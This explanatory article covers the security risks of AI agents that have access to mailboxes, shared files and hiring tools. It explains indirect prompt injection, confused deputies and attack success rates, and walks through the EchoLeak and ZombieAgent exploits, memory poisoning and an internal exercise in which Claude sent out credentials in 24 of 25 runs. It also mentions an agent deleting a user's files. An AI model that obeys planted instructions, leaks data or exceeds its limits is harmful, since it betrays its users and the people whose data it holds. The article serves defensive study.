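# Security risks when AI agents get access to email, documents and personnel decisions

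## What an AI agent with access to an account can do

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools such as a mailbox, a web browser or a file store. Millions of people set one up in 2026, and handling email is a popular use. Employers use AI models to work through shared documents and screen job applicants. To do such work, an agent needs access to accounts that hold private information. That access can lead to damage if somebody tricks the model or steals a login, if the software has a bug, or if the agent gets the task wrong.

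The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. This is close to the description above.

When a chatbot only writes text, nothing further happens until a person acts on its answer. The model inside an agent also produces only text, but the program around it, which engineers call the harness, can act on that text. The harness gives the model a list of tools, which are operations it can request, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. When the model's output contains such a request, the harness runs it and adds the result to the text that the model works from. The model then produces its next output, and the loop continues until the task ends. The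 same model can therefore be a chatbot in one product and an agent in another, depending on the tools each product gives it.

A connector is the link through which an agent reads or acts in an outside service such as Gmail or SharePoint. OpenAI calls connectors "apps". Its guide for school administrators, *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026), lists Outlook, Gmail, SharePoint, Google Drive and Dropbox among the services that ChatGPT can fetch information from and write back to.

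### Tokens and scopes

Before an agent can open a mailbox, the mail service needs proof that the owner agreed. The crude way is to give the outside company the account password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind most such connections today, lists four problems with this. The company has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets access to the whole account even if it needs only a small part. The owner can revoke one company's access only by changing the password, which cuts off all the others too. And a break-in at any of these companies exposes everything the password protects.

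Under OAuth the outside company gets an access token instead, a string of characters that lets software act in the account without the password. Hardt's example is a woman who wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She signs in to a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request. The server then issues the printing service a token, so the service never receives her password. Each token has a lifetime and a scope, which is the list of actions it allows. The server may also issue a refresh token, which the software can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires, so an agent can go on reading mail for months after its user last signed in.

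Scopes can be fine-grained. In Google's list for Gmail, one scope covers reading messages and settings, another covers only sending, and a third covers reading, composing and sending. The widest adds permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. Another allows access to labels and headers but not the text of messages. Google tells developers to choose the narrowest scope possible, and it puts read access to a whole mailbox in a stricter class than sending alone.

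A scope limits the kinds of action an assistant can take, but not the purpose of those actions. No scope on Google's list restricts sending to a particular recipient, so an assistant that has permission to send mail in order to answer a supplier can send mail to anyone.

### One request, step by step

Take a harmless request: summarise today's mail and answer the supplier.

The user first connects the mailbox. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, a ChatGPT user does this by choosing the app, signing in to the account and reviewing the listed permissions. For Google accounts, ChatGPT requests the scopes that its enabled actions need, according to OpenAI's help page on Google apps. The user therefore approves in advance whatever those actions might need in any later task, and today's request about the supplier uses the same permissions. Google then issues the token. At this point,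 the agent has not received any text from outsiders or sent any mail.

When the user types the request, the harness adds it to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its output. The context also contains the developer's standing instructions and the list of tools. The model requests today's messages, the connector passes the request to Gmail with the token, and Gmail checks the token and returns the messages, which the harness adds to the context. Anyone who knows the address, including a stranger, can therefore get text into the context through a subject line, the body of a message or the old thread quoted beneath it. An invoice attached by the supplier, or a web page the model opens to check a delivery date, brings in more outside text.

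The model's summary stays in the conversation. To reply, the model produces a request to send a message, filling in the recipient, subject, body and perhaps an attachment. It generates all of this from a context in which strangers may have written most of the words.

The user's settings determine whether anyone reviews the reply before it is sent. A ChatGPT user can choose to approve every action, approve only changes, let low-risk actions through, or, for some apps and accounts, allow all actions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives sending an email as an example of an action that may need review. These settings control when ChatGPT asks for approval but don't change the token or its scope, so a user who wants to withdraw access has to disconnect the account.

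If the agent goes ahead with the reply, Gmail receives a valid token that permits sending, and it sends the message from the user's own address. The message can leak data in its text, in an attachment or through an extra recipient. Gmail can't distinguish replies the user wanted from ones they didn't, because both arrive with the same token.

Data can also leave an account in less obvious ways. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can draw on material from connected apps when it writes web search queries, so a detail from a private message can end up in a search. A web address can also contain data, which reaches whoever runs the site when the agent opens it. Other connected apps may receive context from the conversation, and an agent with write access to a file store may be able to change who can open a file. Several of these leaks can happen while the agent is still gathering information, before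 it drafts a reply.

Eligible ChatGPT users can set up a task that runs whenever a new Gmail message arrives, or only when the sender or subject meets certain conditions. An outsider's email can then start the agent without the user typing anything, as well as supply text to it. The task has only the access that the connection already had, and it pauses if an action needs approval.

### Why text in a message can work as an instruction

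Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the text is in the user's own prompt, such as when a customer tries to get a company's chatbot to break the company's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in content the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. The user has then done nothing wrong and may never see the text. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions that lead the user's agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker.

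An ordinary mail program can display such a message all day without obeying it, because the program's instructions are in its code and the message is only something to put on the screen. A language model has no such division. The developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email reach it as one stream of text, and it continues the stream. A technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, described the model as "simply predicting the most likely next token from the text so far". (A token in this sense is a word or a piece of one, and has nothing to do with access tokens.)

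Developers try to restore the division between instructions and data. They mark which parts of the context are data, train models to give priority to the developer's and user's instructions, and run detectors over incoming text. These measures help, but the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes them all as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that inherently lacks it. SQL injection is an older and better-understood fault, in which a website passes a visitor's input to its database in a way that makes the database run the input as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

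In an early paper on indirect prompt injection, *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake and colleagues (2023) argued that an attacker can remotely affect an application's users once the application feeds a model content from anywhere and lets it call other services. They demonstrated this on their own test applications and on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. These research demonstrations came more than three years before the consumer agents of 2026, but the problem has outlasted the products the researchers tested. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found with simulated users that outside content could steer an agent's recommendations towards a chosen product even when no private data left the system.

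### How far access has spread

For most of the time since 2023, the typical AI product was a chatbot, and mainly enthusiasts and software developers gave agents access to their email. That changed quickly in the second half of 2026.

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, on 8 September 2026. It sends email, books travel, fills in forms and keeps working after its user closes the app. Users decide whether Muse can only read their email or also send it. A separate program on the same machine checks what Muse sends to the internet. Muse has paid tiers at $20 and $100 a month, but Meta's AI chief told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*).

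By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts, according to a report on Meta's earnings call by Veiga (2026), *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which drew on internal data from some weeks after the launch, put the number of people giving Muse at least one prompt a week at just over 3 million. On the October call, Mark Zuckerberg said that about a quarter of those who had set it up were using it daily, according to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. That would be about 2.5 million people on a base of 10 million. Zuckerberg also named connecting email and calendars as a popular use. None of these figures is a count of connected mailboxes, which would be more useful here.

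OpenAI released its rival product, Dots, later in September to subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened Dots to those paying $20 and to users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A dot can browse, send email and make purchases through the accounts its user connects. It has its own computer and works between conversations.

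*Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) mentions in passing that Dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager. This deserves more attention. A connector uses a token whose scope limits what the agent can do. An agent that signs in to a website as a person would has no such limit, and unless something else restricts it, it can do whatever its user can do on that site.

At work, an administrator often decides whether agents are available. OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*, date ChatGPT Work, an agent that operates across a company's connected apps and files, to 9 July 2026. Since 18 November, dots have been available in eligible enterprise, education and healthcare workspaces unless an administrator opts out, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. An employer can therefore have agents in its workspace without having decided to, although this default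 does not connect anyone's mailbox.

Hiring tools are also at risk, though many of them cannot send email. A system that screens CVs reads documents written by outsiders, all of whom have a stake in the result. The news site The Record illustrated the NCSC's warning with the example of a candidate hiding text in a CV.

### Four causes of harm

Leaks of private files look much the same whatever caused them. It is still useful to distinguish the causes, because they need different remedies and because people tend to blame the AI for all of them.

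The cause specific to AI is manipulation of the model, in which an attacker's text changes what the model requests. The access token is genuine and the mail service works as intended, so the service carries out the request.

An ordinary software fault can expose data without anyone tricking the model. If a connector returns one customer's files to another because a programmer left out a check, the model may have worked correctly, and a patch fixes the fault permanently. Agents make such faults more likely to matter because an agent inherits the weaknesses of every tool it uses. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the AI's developer may not know about some of these weaknesses.

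A thief who steals a credential can use it without involving the AI model. A thief with the password can sign in as the owner, and one with a working access token can often use it directly, within its scope, until it expires or the owner revokes it. Giving an agent access to the account adds one more company that holds credentials worth stealing.

An agent can also cause harm through its own error or misbehaviour, without an attacker. It may carry out a harmless request in a way its user never intended, or exceed a limit it was given. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted an account of giving an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. According to Axios's retelling, the agent then deleted files from her Mac. The evidence is her own post, but it reports an actual loss, whereas the Forum's forwarded inbox is an illustration and the attacks on Bing Chat were research.

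Real incidents can have more than one cause. For example, a tool that an attacker has tampered with can run malicious code, which is a conventional software compromise, and can also return text that manipulates the model. Patching the tool fixes the code, but text from other sources, such as a stranger's email, can still manipulate the model.

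## Why access makes manipulation more damaging

An agent with access to email can be manipulated into forwarding the user's mail, whereas a manipulated chatbot gives the user a bad answer, which they may notice and can ignore.

The argument that access raises the stakes has four premises:

1. The agent reads text written by strangers.
2. The model can't reliably tell that text from its user's instructions.
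3. The agent holds some of its user's authority.
4. The agent has a way to send data out or to change something.

If all four hold, a stranger can sometimes use the user's authority without having it themselves. In published tests, the success rate of such attacks ranges from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the safeguards and the wording of the attack. Most of the serious disagreement is therefore about whether models can tell instructions from other text. The rest depends largely on how people set up the agent.

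### Strangers can write to the agent

Anyone who knows a mailbox's address can write to it, and an attacker doesn't even have to pick a victim. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that one email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it, if the attack works. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. This one dates from 1 September 2026.)

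An agent that reads only a company's own files is less exposed but still at risk, because those files include invoices, CVs, contracts and text copied from the web. Anthropic's May 2026 article *How we contain Claude across products* warns that auditing a connector doesn't audit the data it fetches. Reviewers can find nothing wrong with a connector's code, and it can still fetch a document in which somebody has planted instructions.

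The engineers also worry about memory, because many agents keep notes from one session to the next, and planted text that gets into those notes returns to the context every time the agent starts. An agent could be working on its user's own spreadsheet on Thursday with a stranger's sentence from Monday still in its context. An agent can avoid this problem only by reading nothing but its user's own words, which is difficult because users often paste in text that other people wrote.

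### The model goes by how text sounds

Developers label the parts of a model's context to distinguish the user's messages from the output of tools, such as a fetched email. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, investigated whether models use these labels to work out who is speaking, and concluded that they rely mostly on the style of the text.

The researchers took ordinary passages of web text and wrapped each one in five different labels: the developer's instructions, the user's message, the model's private reasoning, the model's answer and the output of a tool. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify a passage's label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical under every label, the probe could learn only how the label itself affected the model's internal state.

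Next, the researchers ran the probe on a conversation about gardening and found that the labels made almost no difference. With the correct labels, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% when they removed all the labels and 85% when they put the whole conversation under the user's label. In that last case, the probe gave the same reasoning only a 2% probability of being user text. The researchers saw a similar pattern in several models when they put text written in a user's style under the tool label, which is roughly what happens when an agent opens a malicious email.

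This is bad for security because the attacker controls the style of the text, even though the developer controls its label. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data and sorted them by how strongly the probe misclassified the attacker's text as a trusted source. The success rate was 2% where the misclassification was weakest and 70% where it was strongest. That is only a correlation, but a separate experiment gives better evidence of cause. The researchers rewrote attacks that imitated a trusted source, keeping the argument but removing the imitation, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

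On this account, a model can resist an attack in two ways. It can identify the text as coming from a tool and therefore having no authority, which would protect it even against new wording. Or it can match the text to attacks from its training, which works until somebody finds a new wording. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely mostly on matching. A test made up of familiar attacks doesn't distinguish between these methods, so a model can score very well and still be easy to fool.

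In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave an agent a fake secret, told it to keep the secret, and had it read web pages containing planted instructions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, withstood ten kinds of openly worded attack, each tried 20 times. They then reworded the same request to make the leak look like a routine part of the job. With the two most effective versions, GPT-4o leaked the secret every time.

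A follow-up test helps explain why. When Rahman and Kim deleted the instruction to keep the secret, the success rate of the reworded attacks rose from about 32% to 38%, which could be noise. If GPT-4o had been weighing the rule against the request, deleting the rule should have made a much bigger difference. The model seems to have processed the reworded request as part of its task, to which the rule about disclosure didn't apply. A separate detector that only checked whether a page contained an injection caught every reworded version.

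GPT-4o is an old model by now, and its results don't show that agents in late 2026 leak secrets on request. When the researchers wrote 13 new pages from scratch around new ideas, the attacks failed in all 130 trials. The ChatGPT product also resisted them in all 48 valid trials, for reasons the researchers could not determine. But resisting every obvious attack turned out to be poor evidence that an agent would resist the next wording, and an attacker can try several. Rahman and Kim calculate that an attacker who tried three wordings of their most effective technique would succeed about 96% of the time.

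### What the measured rates show

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Anthropic publishes more of these figures than its competitors. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents, including Anthropic's from May 2026 and OpenAI's from April. Anthropic reported results for four kinds of use and showed how the success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave one score, for connectors tested against known attacks. Google published no injection results. The rates below therefore describe Claude models and may not hold for Muse or Dots.

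AI models are generally getting better at resisting manipulation. The security firm Gray Swan runs contests in which people attack AI models, and it builds tests from the results. In November 2025, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. By May 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of about 0.1% for single attempts on Claude Opus 4.7 and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to earlier failures.

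The September system card reports that, on a newer Gray Swan test of indirect injection, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. The best model from any other developer had a rate of 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Attacks on Fable 5.1 never succeeded when it worked through tools, but they succeeded 4.1% of the time after fifteen attempts when it operated a computer screen. The tool-use result is encouraging because tool use is closer to how an agent reads mail through a connector.

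Resistance to prompt injection during browsing has also improved a lot. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, injected text hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts, compared with 3.70% for Claude Opus 5. With the product's safeguards, the rate for Opus 5 was zero across 129 scenarios. The Decoder called that a big deal because OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

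An attack success rate close to zero should be treated with caution, partly because it depends on the attacks as well as the model. When Opus 5 came out, its rate after fifteen attempts on the Gray Swan test was 2.0%. In the September system card, the same model's rate was 4.8% on a version of the test with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic had also changed some of the test conditions, so the new attacks may not account for the whole rise.

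A stronger attacker can succeed much more often. For the September card, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 programming tasks and gave it 200 attempts at each of the same tasks. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and in 12.80% when Anthropic switched on detectors that inspect incoming text. Even with the detectors on, it broke 36 of the 40 tasks at least once. Anthropic regards this as a stress test that strongly favours the attacker, because a real one usually can't practise on the exact target and risks detection with every try. That seems fair, but both success rates are still far above 0.1%.

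All of those successes against Fable 5.1 without detectors occurred when the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. The system hands some requests about hacking to Opus 4.8 for unrelated safety reasons. The attacker never succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A user who chooses the newest model can therefore have an older one handling some of the work, so the product's resistance to manipulation depends on which model answers each request.

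In August, Anthropic published the results of a test it had commissioned of Claude Code, its programming agent. None of 720 attacks succeeded while the agent ran in auto mode, in which a second AI system, rather than the user, checks risky actions. Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, a researcher's attack on Opus 5 in auto mode worked in most of a handful of runs, according to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

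Even without that attack, the 720 failed attempts would be weaker evidence than they seem. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 720 would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%. The test also ran 72 scenarios ten times each, so it covered less variety than 720 different scenarios would have.

### What a small rate adds up to

The following calculations are illustrations, not forecasts. Suppose that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and that the outcome of one attempt doesn't affect the others. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.5%. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 63%.

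Anthropic measured 5–6% for Opus 4.7 after 100 attempts, well below the 9.5% expected if the attempts were independent. This suggests that they were not, but "about 0.1%" is a rounded number, and a true rate of 0.055% per attempt would give roughly the measured result even if the attempts were independent. The older figures for Opus 4.5 are better evidence, because rounding can't explain the gap between the measured 63% and the expected 99%.

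| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Same number, if independent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% after 15 | 8.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% | Anthropic |
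| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% | Anthropic |

The likely explanation is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Imagine 100 tasks, of which 94 are impossible to break, while in each of the other six an attempt works one time in 60. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.1%. After 100 attempts at every task, the attacker has broken about 5% of them, and can never get beyond 6%. Persisting against one well-protected target would then achieve little, so an attacker does better by trying many targets, some of which will be easy to break.

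An agent with millions of users gives attackers many targets. If an attacker sent one message to each of 10 million users and 0.1% of the messages worked, about 10,000 attacks would succeed. Roughly 10 million people had set up Muse by October 2026, but the 0.1% rate comes from tests of a different company's models. In practice, spam filters would stop many of the messages, and many agents would never open the ones that got through.

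The 10,000 is also an average, and a single mass mailing could have a very different result. Copies of the same email tend to succeed or fail together when they reach the same model. In Rahman and Kim's tests, individual wordings of one technique succeeded anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, so a mailing might fail in every inbox or work in a large share of them, depending on its wording. An attacker who can find a good wording before sending anything could do much better than the average.

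### The agent acts with its user's authority

Security engineers call this kind of problem a confused deputy, after Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper describes a compiler, a program that turns source code into software, on a computer shared by many customers. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

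A program becomes a confused deputy when someone without its legitimate authority gets it to use that authority on their behalf. Ordinary access checks don't prevent this. In Hardy's example, nobody stole a password or broke into anything, and the operating system correctly let the compiler write to a directory it had permission to use. A mail service likewise works correctly when it accepts a valid token from a manipulated agent. Stronger passwords or a second login step wouldn't help, because the user has already logged in.

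Hardy's compiler was easier to fix than an agent is. Programmers can require the customer to supply permission along with the file name, so that the compiler uses the customer's authority for the customer's file and its own authority for the statistics. This works because the compiler tracks where each file name came from. In an ordinary agent, the model processes the user's words and the stranger's in the same context, and when it requests to send a message, nothing attached to the request records whose words prompted it.

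Every agent has some authority, since one with none would be a chatbot, but the people who connect it decide how much. A confused agent has less authority to misuse if it can read email but not send it. Anthropic's engineers say a company can deploy an agent that only reads from a database far more widely than one that can write to the company's live systems.

### The agent has a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three conditions that together let an attacker trick an agent into collecting private data and sending it out. The agent has access to the data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. A mail connector with permission to read and send email meets all three conditions by itself.

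The idea is useful because it doesn't depend on how clever the model is. A user can't judge whether an attack success rate of 0.1% will hold when attackers try new wording, but can usually tell whether an agent reads private mail, opens messages from strangers and sends things out. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and argues that in web security 95% is a failing grade because attackers concentrate on whatever gets through. He thinks the reliable protection is to remove one of the three abilities. In June 2026, he wrote that the ability to send data out is the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful.

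A good deal of experience supports this advice. Willison's 2025 article lists more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which researchers had demonstrated such leaks since 2023. The developers promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route that let the data out rather than by making the model harder to fool. But users also combine tools from different makers, such as one that reads private files and another that opens web pages, and neither maker can see that they are being used together.

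The trifecta describes data theft, so it leaves out harm that doesn't require sending data out. An agent that can't send anything can still delete a folder or change a shared document. A CV-screening model may output only a score, and an applicant can benefit from manipulating that score without stealing any data. The confused deputy describes these cases better because it covers any misuse of authority.

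### Blast radius

Blast radius is the most damage an agent could cause if it is manipulated or goes wrong. Unlike the trifecta, it covers accidents as well as attacks. It is separate from the chance of failure, but safety claims about agents often confuse the two. A low attack success rate means that failures are rare but doesn't indicate how much damage one would cause.

A manipulated agent that can read and send mail can expose years of correspondence and write to anybody in its owner's name. Mailboxes also receive password-reset messages, which the attacker asks for in Willison's example of a malicious email. An attacker who obtains them can reach accounts that the user never connected to the agent.

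Anthropic's engineers write that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage "only grows" as models become more capable and people give them more access. By May 2026, Claude routinely had enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. The engineers would have refused to grant that access a year earlier, but they say it makes the company's developers more productive.

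These trends have opposite effects on risk, and it isn't obvious which is stronger. If developers halve the chance that an attack succeeds while users connect four times as many equally sensitive accounts, the expected damage doubles. A product can therefore do better than its predecessor on every robustness test and still put its users at greater risk. A more capable model can also do more damage with the same access. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it judged the potential damage too great.

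The engineers also argue that refusing to deploy agents has drawbacks, which grow as agents take on work that used to need a person or a team. This is true, although their company sells agents. It supports limiting what an agent can reach, as the engineers conclude, but gives little support to relying on the model's good behaviour.

### When the user delivers the attack

An attacker can also trick a user into giving the agent malicious instructions, rather than planting them in something the agent reads. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested this in an exercise the company controlled. The researcher sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt read like a list of routine setup steps, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. The company then repeated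 the prompt, 25 times in all, and Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of those runs.

This was a direct prompt injection carried out as an exercise, so no criminal obtained anything. All 25 runs used the same prompt. The 24 successes therefore show how reliably that prompt worked, and don't imply a 96% success rate for attacks in general.

The developer's low attack rates come from tests of indirect injection, in which the user asks for something such as a summary and an email contains a different instruction. Models and detectors can learn to spot that mismatch. When the instruction comes from the user, there is no mismatch to spot, which is why the model failed almost every time. People do ask programming agents to handle credentials and contact outside services, so an agent that refused every such request would be of little use. Anthropic's engineers conclude that the only defence that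 works here is to limit, from outside the model, which files the agent can open and where it can send data.

After the exercise, staff posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the post could expose them to the attack. The engineers added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

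### Couldn't a human employee be fooled too?

Criminals deceive clerks, accountants and executives every day, and companies still give these employees email. Anthropic's engineers say that a human contractor given the same list of steps would have done what Claude did. They didn't test any contractors, but the claim is plausible, and the exercise began with a deceived employee. If people are just as gullible, holding agents to a higher standard may seem unfair.

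People can be worse than automated checks at stopping dangerous commands. The article that reported the 720 failed attacks also described a study in which 1,053 paid testers supervised a programming agent. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic says auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands, and Willison accepts this as a good reason to prefer it to constant human approval. Any case for human judgment has to account for the testers' low refusal rate, although the study concerns people who click through requests, and an employee who does the work personally may pay more attention.

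The same trick can work on many AI agents at once because copies of a model share weaknesses. A wording that works on one copy has a good chance of working on others with similar settings, and the agents can all act on it within the same hour, including at night when their users are asleep. Human clerks vary more, so a message that fools one may not fool the next, who is in a different mood and has a different boss.

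An agent's speed and broad access make each successful manipulation more damaging. A human assistant tricked into copying a year of correspondence needs time, and may become suspicious after the first dozen messages. An agent can search the whole mailbox and the shared drive in a single task. Companies also tend to divide access among their staff, so that the person who handles invoices can't open personnel files. If a user connects an agent to everything for convenience, the agent brings the data into one context, where a single planted instruction can affect all of it.

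A clerk who gets a strange request can ask a colleague about it in person, and may know that the supplier's owner never writes on Sundays. Models often turn down strange requests too, as the low attack rates show, but an agent usually has only the text in its context to go on, and the attacker may have written part of that text. Letting an agent work unattended also removes the chance for a person to notice a problem while doing the task. If the employee in Anthropic's exercise had needed to type the step that sent the credentials, they might have stopped to think.

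The agent also has advantages over human employees. It applies the same rules to the thousandth message as to the first. A developer who finds a weakness can improve every copy of the agent within days, while a company has to train each new employee to spot fraud.

An agent's software can log every action, which no clerk does, but the log may not help anyone notice that something is wrong. After a successful manipulation, it shows only an authorised request that went through. An investigator can still use it to establish which data left the organisation.

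Revocable access is the most important advantage because it directly limits the damage a manipulated agent can do. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, each session gets its own token with a reduced scope, and the company can cancel that token without affecting the user's own. An employer can easily give an agent access to one folder for ten minutes, which is hard to do with a clerk, so there is little reason to give the agent all of its user's access.

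## How private data gets out

Data exposure occurs when private data reaches a person or system that isn't supposed to have it. The best-known kind is exfiltration, which means moving the data to an unauthorised recipient, for example by sending an attacker copies of a user's email. An agent can also expose data by posting it where the wrong colleagues can read it, or by summarising a message that the company told it to leave alone. The data could be anything the agent can open, including correspondence, passwords and job applicants' records.

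Researchers have extracted private data from agents by planting instructions in an email and by just asking for it. They have also found bugs in the software around the model that let an outsider set an agent to work. Other leaks involved no attacker. In the cases described here, all the attackers were researchers running tests, and the known victims were people whose own software went wrong.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

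Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the email, files and chats that the employee can open and adding relevant passages to the model's context. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the security company Aim Security's research team, told Microsoft that an outsider could exploit this with a single email. Once the email was in Copilot's context, its text could make the model send out other data from the same context. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak.

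The flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot was called "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could reach any data in Copilot's context. *Aim Security*, a blog post by the vendor Rankiteo, lists Outlook emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Copilot doesn't load all of these at once, so a single attack would probably have reached only some of them.

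Aim Security calls the problem an "LLM scope violation", in which someone manipulates a language model into leaking information beyond its intended context, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). ("Scope" here does not mean the scope of an access token.) Copilot had permission to read the private files, and the email had arrived in the normal way. The problem began when both were in the same context, because a stranger's text in the email could then affect what the model did with the files.

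Microsoft already had a classifier to detect injected instructions and a safeguard that removed links. The attack got past both by chaining several bypasses, according to *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral. Safeguards that each stop most attacks can still fail together if an attacker designs one message to pass all of them.

Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Customers didn't have to do anything. There was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. In their subtitle, Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its type. It was real in the sense that it worked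 on a product that companies were using.

Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack as an extended version of ones already seen in a dozen products, and as another case of the lethal trifecta. Customers were exposed for about four months to a flaw they didn't know about. Aim Security withheld the details until Microsoft had fixed it, which made the attack harder to copy but also gave cautious companies no reason to switch Copilot off.

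### ZombieAgent and ChatGPT's memory

In 2025, the security company Radware found that one email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent leak data from a Gmail inbox. OpenAI responded by restricting how ChatGPT opens web addresses. Radware researcher Zvika Babo then found a way around the restriction, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. Radware named the new group of flaws ZombieAgent.

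In the attack described in Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the victim only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with Gmail. ChatGPT would then read the attacker's email along with the others, and the data would leave through OpenAI's servers before the user saw anything. The attacker could get Gmail and Outlook messages, files in Google Drive and material on GitHub, where programmers store code, as well as the user's past chats and anything ChatGPT had saved to memory about them.

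ChatGPT's memory feature, which is on by default, makes such an attack last longer. Radware showed that a malicious file, shared with ChatGPT once, could plant instructions in the notes ChatGPT keeps about its user. ChatGPT then carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, even in a new chat. OpenAI had foreseen some of this and limited the use of memory and connectors in the same chat, but Babo found a gap in the limits.

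An ordinary prompt injection ends when the agent finishes the task, so the attacker gets only the data the agent could reach by then. If the injection is saved in the agent's memory, the attacker can also collect what the user types in later conversations. Closing the chat doesn't remove the injection, and the user may have no reason to look through the stored notes.

In a further demonstration, Radware altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading and potentially harmful medical advice without any data leaving the account. Radware also showed how an attack could spread to people whose addresses were in the victim's inbox.

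Babo reported the flaws on 26 September 2025 and sent a stronger version of the attack three days later. Radware says this version succeeded 100% of the time but doesn't say how many attempts that covers. The company that handles OpenAI's bug reports had reproduced the attack by 30 September, and OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December. *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that OpenAI restricted ChatGPT from opening links that come from emails, with some exceptions. An aggregator is a weak source, but the change would fit the usual pattern, in which the developer blocks the route by which data leaves and the model remains about as easy to fool as before.

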